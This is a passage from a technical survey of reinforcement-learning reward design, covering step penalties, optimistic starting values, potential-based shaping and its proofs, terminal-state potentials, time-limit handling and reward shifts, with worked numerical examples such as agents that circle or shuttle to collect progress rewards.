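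They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, under two rewards. One gave +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave −1 per step and 0 at the goal. For each restart rate, they did 2,048 training runs of 150,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they tested the car without restarts or random moves and counted the runs in which it reached the goal within 200 steps.

| Valley | +1 at the goal | −1 per step |
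|---|---|---|
| Extended (−1.7) | Moderate restart rates speed up learning | Little difference, slight harm at the highest rates |
| Standard (−1.2) | No benefit | No benefit |

Under the +1 reward in the extended valley, moderate restart rates made the car reach the goal more often during training because they cut short its trips into the trap. Very frequent restarts left it no time to build up speed. According to the paper, the result differs under the penalty because every move provides feedback, so finding the goal is no longer the main difficulty.

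This fits Koenig and Simmons' account. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.98, wandering forever returns −50 under the penalty, so a network whose estimates begin near 0 is optimistic. But the experimenters did not vary the starting values, so their results can't separate optimism from other effects of frequent feedback. They also tuned the training settings separately for each reward, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 40 times higher under the penalty. Learning speed therefore can't be compared directly between the two rewards, although comparing restart rates within each reward is sound.

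### Where the benefit weakens

A penalty can guide an agent only if the agent uses its Q-values to choose actions. In another of the resetting paper's tasks, an open grid of 120 by 120 squares, the agent moved at random throughout training. Restarts still helped, but a penalty could not have shortened the search.

When outcomes are random, a few unlucky ones can push the Q-value of a good action below its true value, and an agent that always picks the highest Q-value may then never try that action again. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimistic starting values combined with a small enough learning rate make this unlikely. They also tested a task with an easy goal worth 1 and a harder one worth 10. Learners with low starting values settled on the easy goal for so long that purely random exploration did better. Optimistic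 learners found the better goal exponentially faster as the number of states grew.

Optimistic starting values can slow learning, because the agent has to try many options before it gives up on them. In a simpler task with only one goal, Lim and DeJong's optimistic learner was slower than one with low but non-zero starting values, because its estimates began much too high and took longer to correct. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), which studies a sliding-tile game with a huge number of positions, also warns that optimistic values can greatly lengthen training.

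Neural networks weaken the effect most directly. In a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. A network generalises, so lowering the value of one action can also lower the values of similar untried actions. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) concludes that, for this reason, optimistic starting values do not work with neural networks, and instead adds a separate bonus for rarely tried actions. That conclusion looks too strong, since Sun and colleagues improved several neural-network learners by shifting their rewards, but the n³ guarantee doesn't carry over to networks.

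The effect is hard to isolate in practice, as a small robotics experiment shows. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target, with a reward of −1 for every step the object was not at the target. Extra penalties raised the success rate up to a point, and frequent random bonuses of +1 nearly stopped learning. But they trained each version with only one random seed. Their algorithm also relabelled about 80% of its training examples as successes with a fixed reward of 0, so a larger penalty also widened the gap between the rewards for success and failure.

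Random exploration often works better in practice than in the worst case. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) points out that deep reinforcement learning often relies on it, although theory predicts exponential search times in the worst case. A step penalty can save an enormous amount of time in a task like quicksand, but the agent reliably finds the goal without one in the standard Mountain Car valley.

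## Rewards for progress, agents that circled, and potential-based shaping (1994–1999)

A constant step penalty steers an agent away from actions it has already tried, but gives it no information about where the goal is. Designers often know roughly where the goal is and can convey this by rewarding progress towards it. When researchers tried this in the 1990s, some agents learned faster, while others collected the progress rewards over and over without finishing the task. A 1999 paper then proved which extra rewards are safe to add to any task.

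### Robots that fetched pucks

Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, gave progress rewards to a group of up to four wheeled robots. Each robot had to find pucks and carry them to a home area. Grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles were built-in reflexes. The robots had to learn when to use four other behaviours: wandering, heading home, moving away from other robots, and resting. The choice depended on whether the robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night. These conditions have 16 combinations, so a table scoring each of the four behaviours in each combination has 64 entries.

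Matarić argued that a single reward at the end makes learning prohibitively slow for physical robots, and that most physical robots' tasks, unlike mazes, offer some sign of progress. Matarić used two progress rewards. The first applied whenever a robot was carrying a puck, and was positive if the robot got closer to home, negative if it moved farther away and zero if the distance stayed the same. The second applied when a robot was near another one, and was positive if it moved away and negative if it didn't.

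The experiment compared three reward schemes, each in 20 trials of 15 minutes. Matarić worked out the best policy by hand, then measured how much of it the robots learned.

| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck | Q-learning | At most a third |
| Five events, such as grasping a puck or dropping it in the wrong place | Running totals | At least half |
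| The same five events and the two progress rewards | Running totals | At least two thirds |

With running totals, a robot added up all the rewards it had received for each behaviour under each combination of conditions. It tried untested behaviours first and otherwise chose the one with the highest total. Because Matarić changed the learning rule together with the rewards, the gap between the first two rows could come from either. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, but a robot that made no progress for a while gave up its current behaviour and tried another, so some of the improvement may come from this extra exploration.

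A robot that was carrying a puck and dodging obstacles could enter the home area by accident, and it would then credit the dodging with the delivery. Regular rewards for getting closer to home also reduced the effect of these accidents, even though radio delays often gave the robots inaccurate estimates of their own positions.

A robot that carried a puck back and forth would earn a reward on the way in and incur a penalty on the way out. These would cancel exactly only if they were the same size and the robot moved at the same speed in both directions, which the thesis does not require.

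### The bicycle and the soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, quotes their explanation that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

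A circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and takes it 40 metres farther away on the other half. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained and there is no penalty for metres lost, 25 laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and each further lap earns more. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent can't earn anything after that.

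Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, describes a version of the bicycle problem in which the designer adds a reward for balancing. The balancing rewards add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent does best to keep circling. Randløv and Alstrøm instead attributed their bicycle's circling to the reward for approaching the goal. Either reward can cause circling because the agent can collect it any number of times.

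Parr's other example is a robot soccer player with a reward for scoring and a smaller one for getting the ball. The player learns to vibrate next to the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. In 2016 a boat-racing agent failed in a similar way.

One remedy is to cap what the agent can earn for smaller achievements. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used such a cap to develop a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the programs that score best. They scored each team on a list that ran from getting near the ball, through kicking it, to scoring goals and winning. Each item counted for more than all the earlier items combined, and the score for kicking was capped at a fixed maximum per game. A team that had learned to score goals therefore gained almost nothing from extra kicks. At the 1998 RoboCup,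 a robot soccer competition, the team placed in the middle of the rankings with a win, a draw and a loss.

The cap worked because Andre and Teller scored each game as a whole. An agent that receives a reward after every action in an episode of unknown length needs a different safeguard.

### A loop that earns more than it costs

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to four squares in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between squares gives −1 and the move into the goal gives 100. Without discounting, going straight to the goal returns 100 − 3 = 97.

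To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move between squares that goes toward the goal. A forward move now gives +2 and a backward move still gives −1. Going straight to the goal returns 106, but each step forward and back adds 1, where in the original task it would have reduced the return by 2. An agent that shuttles 1,000 times before it finishes gets a return of 1,106. Without a time limit, the agent can always increase its return by shuttling again before it finishes.

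Discounting can hide the fault. From the last square before the goal, finishing is worth 100, while shuttling forever between that square and the one before it is worth about 49 with γ = 0.99 and about 499 with γ = 0.999. Both values of γ are common, but the bonus makes shuttling worth more than finishing only at the higher one.

The solution is to subtract 3 for every backward move. Going forward then gives +2 and going back gives −4, so a detour of one step forward and back lowers the return by 2, as it did in the original task. Going straight to the goal still returns 106, 9 more than in the original task. Every other route to the goal from the same start also gains exactly 9, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

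### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this solution into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's normal reward R plus a shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The four-square example has no discounting, so γ = 1. The squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. Each forward move between squares raises the potential by 3, and each backward move lowers it by 3.

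The shaping rewards of a whole episode nearly all cancel. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounting multiplies the second shaping reward by γ and the third by γ², so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and the total for an episode of T steps is γ^T·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to the potential energy gained on a climb, which depends only on where the climb starts and ends.

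The agent can't choose its first state, so −Φ(s₀) adds the same amount to every policy's return. But it may be able to choose between several endings, so the designer gives every ending a potential of 0. Otherwise, the shaping could favour one ending over another. If an episode never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

Parr mentions that designers sometimes leave the factor γ out of the definition. Moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back would then add 3 − 3γ to the discounted return, which is 0.03 at γ = 0.99. Including γ reduces this to 0.

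### Why the best actions stay the best

The cancellation deals with whole episodes. Ng and colleagues' theorem can also be proved one action at a time, and Klassen's slides set out this proof. It starts from Bellman's equation for the original task, with Q(s, a) as the true Q-value of action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ × (highest Q in s′)].

The average is over the states s′ that the action might lead to.

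The next step is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and also to add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Adding and subtracting the same amount changes nothing, so

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (highest Q in s′ − Φ(s′))].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s) turns the equation into

Q̂(s, a) = average of [R + F + γ × (highest Q̂ in s′)].

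This is Bellman's equation for the task with shaping. Since the equation has only one solution under the theorem's conditions, the values Q̂ must be the true values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If going left was worth 5 and going right 4 in a state with potential 3, they are now worth 2 and 1, so the agent should still go left.

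The same subtraction applies to any fixed policy. A policy that returned 0.1 less than the best possible from some state still returns 0.1 less with shaping, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

For undiscounted tasks, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end with probability 1. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis' theory is less strict and allows policies that never finish, as long as their return is minus infinity. The four-square row doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because an agent there can shuttle back and forth forever. But shaping does no harm in this example, since shuttling forever still has a return of minus infinity.

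The proof also treats Φ as fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that current systems often change their guidance during training, for example as their estimates improve. Jenner and colleagues credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending the result in 2012 to potentials that vary over time.

### Why no other extra reward is always safe

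Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input variables automatically, restates in full. If an extra reward F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there are transition probabilities (which determine where each action leads) and original rewards for which adding F makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

Jenner and colleagues' version of the argument, for discounted tasks that never end, shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the agent can follow two paths from the same state, and F adds a total of 3 along path A and 1 along path B. If the original rewards make B better by 1, adding F makes A better by 1, and the agent switches to A. A designer who doesn't know the task in advance can't rule this out, so F is safe only if it has the same total along every path from a given state.

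Such an F must come from a potential. Let K(s) be the common total from state s. The total consists of the shaping reward for the first move and the discounted total from the next state, so

K(s) = F + γK(s′), which means that F = K(s) − γK(s′).

Setting Φ = −K gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the definition of potential-based shaping.

The result applies only to extra rewards that must be safe in *every* task. A step penalty doesn't come from a potential, but a designer can add one to the single-exit maze without discounting, and the shortest route is still one of the best policies. The penalty is safe there because the designer knows the maze has only one exit.

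However, Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall. This holds as long as the designer cannot rule out that the agent can choose among the remaining moves.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) go further and characterise every change to the rewards that preserves the best policies in a given task. They are interested in programs that infer a reward function from human behaviour or preferences. Several reward functions may fit the same data, which does not matter if they all lead to the same policy.

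### Is a step penalty a kind of shaping?

In an undiscounted task, potential-based shaping rewards sum to zero around any loop, because the agent ends where it began. A constant penalty of c per step sums to −ck around a loop of k steps, so no potential can produce it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that adding the penalty preserves the best policy. The penalty is part of the task and can change the best policy, as it did when the maze had a trapdoor.

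With discounting, a constant penalty of c per move does come from a potential if the task never ends. If every state has the potential c/(1 − γ), the shaping reward for each move is (γ − 1) × c/(1 − γ) = −c. But a terminal state must have a potential of 0, so the shaping reward for the last move would have to be −c/(1 − γ), while the actual penalty on that move is only c. The difference, γc/(1 − γ), is the bonus for ending an episode that appeared in the formula for the critical penalty.

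Although a potential can't replace the step penalty in a task that ends, it can offset the penalty along the way. Let d be the number of moves from a state to the goal by the shortest route. Without discounting, the designer sets

Φ = −c × d,

with Φ = 0 at every ending. Moving one step closer to the goal raises the potential by c, which cancels the penalty, so the agent receives 0. A move that leaves the distance unchanged gives −c and a move away gives −2c. On reaching the goal after T steps from a start at distance D, the agent has a return of

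G − cT + cD = G − c(T − D).

An agent that reaches the exit loses only the penalties for the steps it wasted. In the maze, with a goal reward of G = 1 and a step penalty of c = 0.01, the 50-step route now returns 1 instead of 0.5, and leaving on step 150 returns 0 instead of −0.5. Taking the trapdoor on the first step returns 0.49 instead of −0.01. All three returns rise by 0.5, so their order stays the same.

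With the trapdoor's new return, the agent receives a large positive reward for failing, which looks wrong at first. The reason is clearer in the earlier example, where the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal on step 30 and −1 for crashing on step 2.

| Step penalty c | Goal | Crash | Goal with shaping | Crash with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.4 | −1.04 | +1.0 | −0.44 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
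| 0.1 | −2.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

With shaping, the shortest route to the goal always returns 1, whatever the size of the penalty. But crashing early still lets the agent avoid 28 penalties. Shaping preserves this advantage, which appears as a positive reward at the crash. Suppose c = 0.1 and the agent's first move takes it from distance 30 to distance 31, for a reward of −0.2. If it then crashes, the potential rises from −3.1 to 0. The penalty, the crash reward and the change in potential add up to −0.1 − 1 + 3.1 = +2.0.

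The critical penalty is still about 0.071, so this potential can't correct a step penalty that is too high. The designer has to lower the penalty or change the terminal rewards.

In the middle row of the table, where c = 0.05, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder for some learners to find. The goal is the best choice, but the crash itself gives +0.5. An agent that starts with Q-values of 0 and always takes the action with the highest Q-value would crash again whenever it returned to the state where it first crashed, because the other actions there still have a value of 0. Without shaping, the crash gives −1.05, so the agent would try something else.

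If rewards are discounted, cancelling the penalty exactly requires setting Φ to the discounted sum of the remaining penalties, −c(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), instead of −c × d. The return from the 50-step route through the maze is then only the discounted terminal reward, about 0.61 at γ = 0.99.

### Choosing a potential

The designer can cancel the penalty on every step of the shortest route only by knowing the distance to the goal from every state, and a designer who knows that has little need for a learning agent. The best potential sets Φ(s) to the true value of each state under the best policy, which the designer would also have to know in advance. Every state in the shaped task then has a value of 0, and Parr points out that *value iteration*, a method that computes values from a complete model of the task, would finish in one round if it started from 0. In practice, the designer can only hope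 for a reasonable estimate of the true values.

Even a rough estimate can be useful. In Parr's example, an agent has to balance a pole on a cart and receives a penalty only when the pole falls. At first the agent can't tell a slightly tilted pole from one that is about to fall. If the potential is minus the angle of the tilt, the agent receives a signal on every move.

Ng and colleagues built their own estimates in two ways, from distance and from subgoals. They tested the distance method on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. With probability 0.8 the agent moved in the direction it chose, and otherwise it moved in a random direction. The random moves guarantee that every policy eventually reaches the goal, as the theorem requires.

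The best policy is obvious here, so the question is how long the agent takes to learn it. When the agent tries to move towards the goal, it gets about 0.8 squares closer on average, because the random moves mostly cancel out. The *Manhattan distance* to the goal is the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross. Dividing it by 0.8 gives an estimate of the number of steps left, and the potential is minus this estimate. A square 8 moves from the goal therefore has a potential of −10. Ng and colleagues also tested a potential half as large. The table shows the reward for each kind of move.

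| Result of the move | No shaping | Half potential | Full potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square closer | −1 | −0.375 | +0.25 |
| No change | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One square farther | −1 | −1.625 | −2.25 |
| Average when heading for the goal | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Without shaping, the agent can't tell from a single reward whether a move was good. With the full potential, a move towards the goal gives a positive reward, but the agent can't gain by going back and forth, because one move closer and one move farther away add up to −2, just as they do without shaping. The half potential gives a weaker signal in the same direction, so using it tests whether the designer needs to get the scale right.

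Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time. The four-square corridor from Koenig and Simmons' analysis is a small example. Without shaping, the agent that breaks ties by going left takes 7 moves in its first episode, then 3, then 5, and 3 from then on. It goes wrong in the third episode because its learned value for going right from square 2 is −2, the same as its out-of-date estimate for going left. With a potential of minus the distance, or minus half the distance, it takes 7 moves in the first episode and 3 in every later one.

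Shaping does not shorten the first episode, because the agent learns a move's shaping reward only by making the move. It shortens later episodes because the agent no longer has to wait for information about the distance to the goal to spread back from the goal one square at a time. With the full potential, each reward already contains that information, and the values of the moves to the right are correct from the start.

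In the other test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The distance to the goal is a poor guide in this task, because an agent standing next to the goal may still have all four flags to collect. Ng and colleagues instead based the potential on the number of flags collected, n:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal. The 5 counts the four flags and the goal, and the 0.5 allows for the agent being about halfway to its next target. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag, to −10 after the fourth. The shaping reward is 0 on all the moves in between, where the agent receives only the usual −1.

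These rewards resemble Matarić's rewards for events such as grasping a puck, except that the agent on the grid can collect each flag only once, while a robot that drops its puck can pick it up again for another reward. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned potential for the flags.

Both grids were favourable tests. The designers knew where the goal was and how reliable the moves were, and no walls stood in the way, so their estimate of the remaining distance was close to the truth. By the theorem, a bad potential can't change the best policy, but Parr warns that it can slow learning and make the agent explore in the wrong places.

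The maze would be a harder test. If its entrance and exit were in opposite corners of a 10×10 grid, the Manhattan distance between them would be 18, but the shortest route takes 50 moves, of which 34 lead closer to the exit and 16 lead away from it. With Φ = −0.01 × the Manhattan distance, the agent receives 0 for each move closer, before the terminal reward, and −0.02 for each move away. The shaping would double the penalty on 16 moves that the agent has to make.

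## Terminal states, time limits and starting values: where the shaping guarantee breaks (2003–2025)

A misleading potential, such as the Manhattan distance in the maze, can slow an agent down but can't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains both facts by proving that, for a learner that stores Q-values, adding shaping rewards has the same effect as starting from different values. The proof has to treat the last move of an episode carefully, and shaping that move incorrectly can make failure the best choice.

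### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora compares two Q-learners. One receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every move. The other receives no shaping, but all its Q-values in state s start higher by Φ(s). Both use the standard update, which moves a Q-value part of the way towards a target:

new Q = old Q + α × (target − old Q), where target = reward + γ × (highest Q in s′).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the update is the simple replacement that Whitehead used.

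Suppose that the two learners have had the same experiences and that their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s). On the next move, the differences between target and old value are

shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

unshaped: r + γ × [(highest Q in s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same terms in a different order, so both Q-values change by the same amount. The tables differed by Φ(s) at the start, so they differ by Φ(s) throughout training.

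The learners also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. This applies to an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and to one that does so except for occasional random moves.

In the four-square corridor with −1 per step, using minus the distance to the goal as the potential is equivalent to giving the three squares before the goal starting values of −3, −2 and −1. This is why the values of the moves to the right were correct from the start.

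Q-learning converges to the true values from any starting values, provided that it keeps trying every action and gradually reduces its learning rate. Wiewiora's proof therefore gives another reason why shaping does not change the best policy, since shaping changes only the values from which learning starts. When the values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly instead of adding shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous or too numerous for a table.

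The equivalence also means that a potential can undo the optimism that makes a step penalty useful. Suppose the reward is −1 per step, γ = 0.9 and Q-values start at 0. A potential of −10 in every state except the goal then has the same effect as starting every Q-value at −10, so the agent walks at random until it finds the goal. Wiewiora warns of this, citing Koenig and Simmons.

### Potentials that change during training

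Designers often want to improve a potential while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there. The potential added on arrival then equals the one subtracted on departure, so the terms still cancel. But starting values cannot reproduce the effect, because they are fixed before the potential changes.

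They tested an extreme case in a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each square received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another version, the upper limit was the square's distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Both versions slowed learning, but over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents still learned the 41-step route.

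*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep revising its potential throughout training. But the guarantee doesn't cover every changing potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in a 2015 method that learns a potential from any advice a person gives. That potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it can lower the values of some actions more than others. Starting the potential at zero doesn't prevent this, although the method's inventors thought it would.

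### The potential left over at the end

Wiewiora's equivalence also requires Φ(end), the potential of the terminal state, to be 0. No actions follow a terminal state, so its value is 0 for both learners. On the last move, the unshaped learner's target is therefore r and the shaped learner's is r + γΦ(end) − Φ(s). If Φ(end) were not 0, their tables would no longer differ by Φ(s).

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the best policy when terminal states have nonzero potential. After N steps, the shaped return still includes γ^N·Φ(last state), and the agent can often choose its last state. In the paper's example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped returns are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with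 no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

A more ordinary mistake can lead an agent to choose failure. Suppose a corridor leads to a goal worth 1 on step 30, and the agent can also jump into a pit worth −1 on step 25. The step penalty is 0.01, with no discounting. The designer sets the potential to 0.1 for each square of progress from the start and resets it to 0 at the goal, but forgets to do the same at the pit, where it stays at 2.5.

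| Potential at the two endings | Return at the goal | Return in the pit |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | +0.70 | −1.25 |
| 0 at both | +0.70 | −1.25 |
| 3.0 at the goal, 2.5 in the pit | +3.70 | +1.25 |
| 0 at the goal, 2.5 in the pit | +0.70 | +1.25 |

Only the half-corrected version in the last row makes the pit the best choice. Leaving both potentials unchanged does no harm here only because the goal has the higher potential.

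Grześ earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to 0 instead. That doesn't work, because the leftover term is then the potential of the state just before the episode ends, which can also differ between endings.

Terminal potentials other than zero can also be safe. Bahrpeyma describes zero as a sufficient convention, since the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions. Without discounting, any potential shared by all terminal states meets that condition, as long as every episode reaches one of them. With discounting, a shared potential C adds γ^N·C to the return, so a positive C favours ending early, much as a step penalty does.

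### When the clock stops the episode

Grześ extends the zero-potential rule to every state where an episode stops, including when the agent runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also require a potential of zero at cut-offs. But the rule does not determine what the agent should learn from a cut-off, which depends on why the time limit exists.

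Pardo and colleagues give different update targets for a limit that belongs to the task and one that exists only in training:

| What happened on the move | Limit belongs to the task | Limit exists only in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached a terminal state | r | r |
| Time ran out | r | r + γ × (value of s′) |
| The episode continued | r + γ × (value of s′ with one step less left) | r + γ × (value of s′) |

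If the time limit is part of the task, rewards after it don't count, so the target for the final step is the last reward alone. The agent must then know how much time is left, because the same square has a different value with 3 steps left than with 100. If the limit exists only to restart training from a new position, the agent should learn as if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*, where bootstrapping means using one estimate to update another.

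Treating a training time limit as a terminal state is a common mistake, and it matters a great deal when steps carry a penalty. Suppose each step gives −1, without discounting, and time runs out as the agent moves from 31 to 30 steps from the goal. The correct target is −1 − 30 = −31. If the learner treats the cut-off as terminal, the target is −1, which omits the 30 penalties still to come and so values running out of time above continuing. Because the same move is only sometimes cut off, its Q-value settles between the two targets.

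When the future holds rewards instead, the same mistake makes it look worse. Pardo and colleagues' small grid has goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of 3 steps. About a third of the updates away from the goals came from cut-offs. At γ = 0.99, the mistake lowers the value of a square two moves from the larger goal from about 47.5 to 31, and the loss is greater for squares farther away. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, but with partial-episode bootstrapping it learned to head for the larger one.

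They also tested a harder grid with −1 per step, a limit of 200 steps and Q-values starting at 0. The learner used *experience replay*, which stores past moves in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a larger memory made learning much worse in this grid. Pardo and colleagues reproduced that result over 30 runs, then corrected the target at cut-offs. Learning became much faster, and the size of the memory made almost no difference. This is good evidence that treating cut-offs as real endings can seriously harm learning in a penalised task, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of cut-offs appearing to end the penalties from the general effect of contradictory targets.

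To see how this remedy fits with a zero potential at cut-offs, let the potential in the example above be minus the distance to the goal. The correct value of the last move with shaping is then −31 − (−31) = 0.

| Learner treats the cut-off as | Potential at the cut-off | Target for the last move |
|---|---|---|
| An ending | 0 | −1 + 31 = +30 |
| An ending | −30 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| A pause | 0 | −1 + 31 + 0 = +30 |
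| A pause | −30 | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 |

The zero potential in the top row reproduces the unshaped task exactly, as the theory promises. It therefore reproduces the false relief too, and the target is 30 too high, just as −1 was 30 higher than −31. A learner that uses Pardo and colleagues' target should instead keep the ordinary potential, as in the bottom row, because the value of the next state already has that potential subtracted from it. The third row shows that the two remedies conflict when combined. The second row is correct only because this potential is exact, so the leftover −30 replaces the missing penalties.

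Discounting can make the leftover small. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of shaping for navigation, limits episodes to 324 steps, so the leftover is at most γ^324 times the largest potential, or about 4% of it at γ = 0.99.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The potential of −10 in the earlier example cancelled a penalty of 1 on every ordinary move. In Müller and Kudenko's more general result, adding any constant b to the rewards corresponds to a potential of b/(γ − 1) in every state.

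Sun and colleagues showed that subtracting a constant from every reward has the effect of optimistic starting values. They also use positive shifts, which make a learner pessimistic about untried actions. This helps when the learner has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't check whether an untried action is any good. In most of their tests of this kind, they added 8 to every reward. Positive shifts improved learning in these tests, while negative ones impeded it.

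Sun and colleagues found the opposite for agents that explore. In Mountain Car and four navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a deep Q-network. A bonus for unfamiliar situations, meant to encourage exploration, made the same network perform worse. They attribute this to the bonus starting near 1 everywhere, which makes it act as a positive shift. The bonus helped once they subtracted a constant to keep it below zero.

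Their argument that a shift never changes the best policy assumes that the shift adds b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, which is true only if episodes never end. Müller and Kudenko point out the missing condition, that the potential must be zero at terminal states. Adding b on the last move as well changes the task, and a negative b again rewards the agent for ending the episode.

With γ = 0.99 and a shift of −0.02, the constant potential is 2. The safe version subtracts 0.02 on each ordinary move and 2 on the last, however the episode ends. This lowers every episode's discounted return by exactly 2, regardless of its length. Subtracting only 0.02 on the last move makes early endings more attractive, including crashes. Sun and colleagues' grid world could end only at the goal, so this problem couldn't appear there.

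### Matching the potential to the rewards

Even a correct potential can mislead a new learner, because the first updates also depend on the task's own rewards and the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko work out when the potential, rewards and starting values together guide the agent correctly. If every action starts with the value Q₀, the first target for a move that doesn't reach the goal is its shaped reward plus γQ₀. The move's Q-value rises above Q₀, so that the agent favours it next time, only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀.

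For two states with Φ(s′) higher than Φ(s), they therefore want

moving up to s′: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

moving back down to s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀

staying in s: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀.

For the last move of an episode, they want

reaching the goal: r_G − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

any other ending or a cut-off: r − Φ(s) < (1 − γ)Q₀.

Since a terminal state has a value of 0, the right-hand side of the last two conditions should strictly be Q₀. This makes no difference when the values start at 0, and the two conditions then combine into r < Φ(s) < r_G. If the goal gives 1 and every other step gives 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. If every step gives −1 and the goal adds nothing, r and r_G are equal, so no potential can satisfy both conditions. The task's rewards then contain no preference for the goal over other endings, and shaping can't supply one.

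Potentials based on minus the distance to the goal violate the last condition when ordinary steps give 0. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 to 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step towards the goal gives at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same discounted total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the best policy does not change. But the first few rewards can encourage a learner to step into the lava again.

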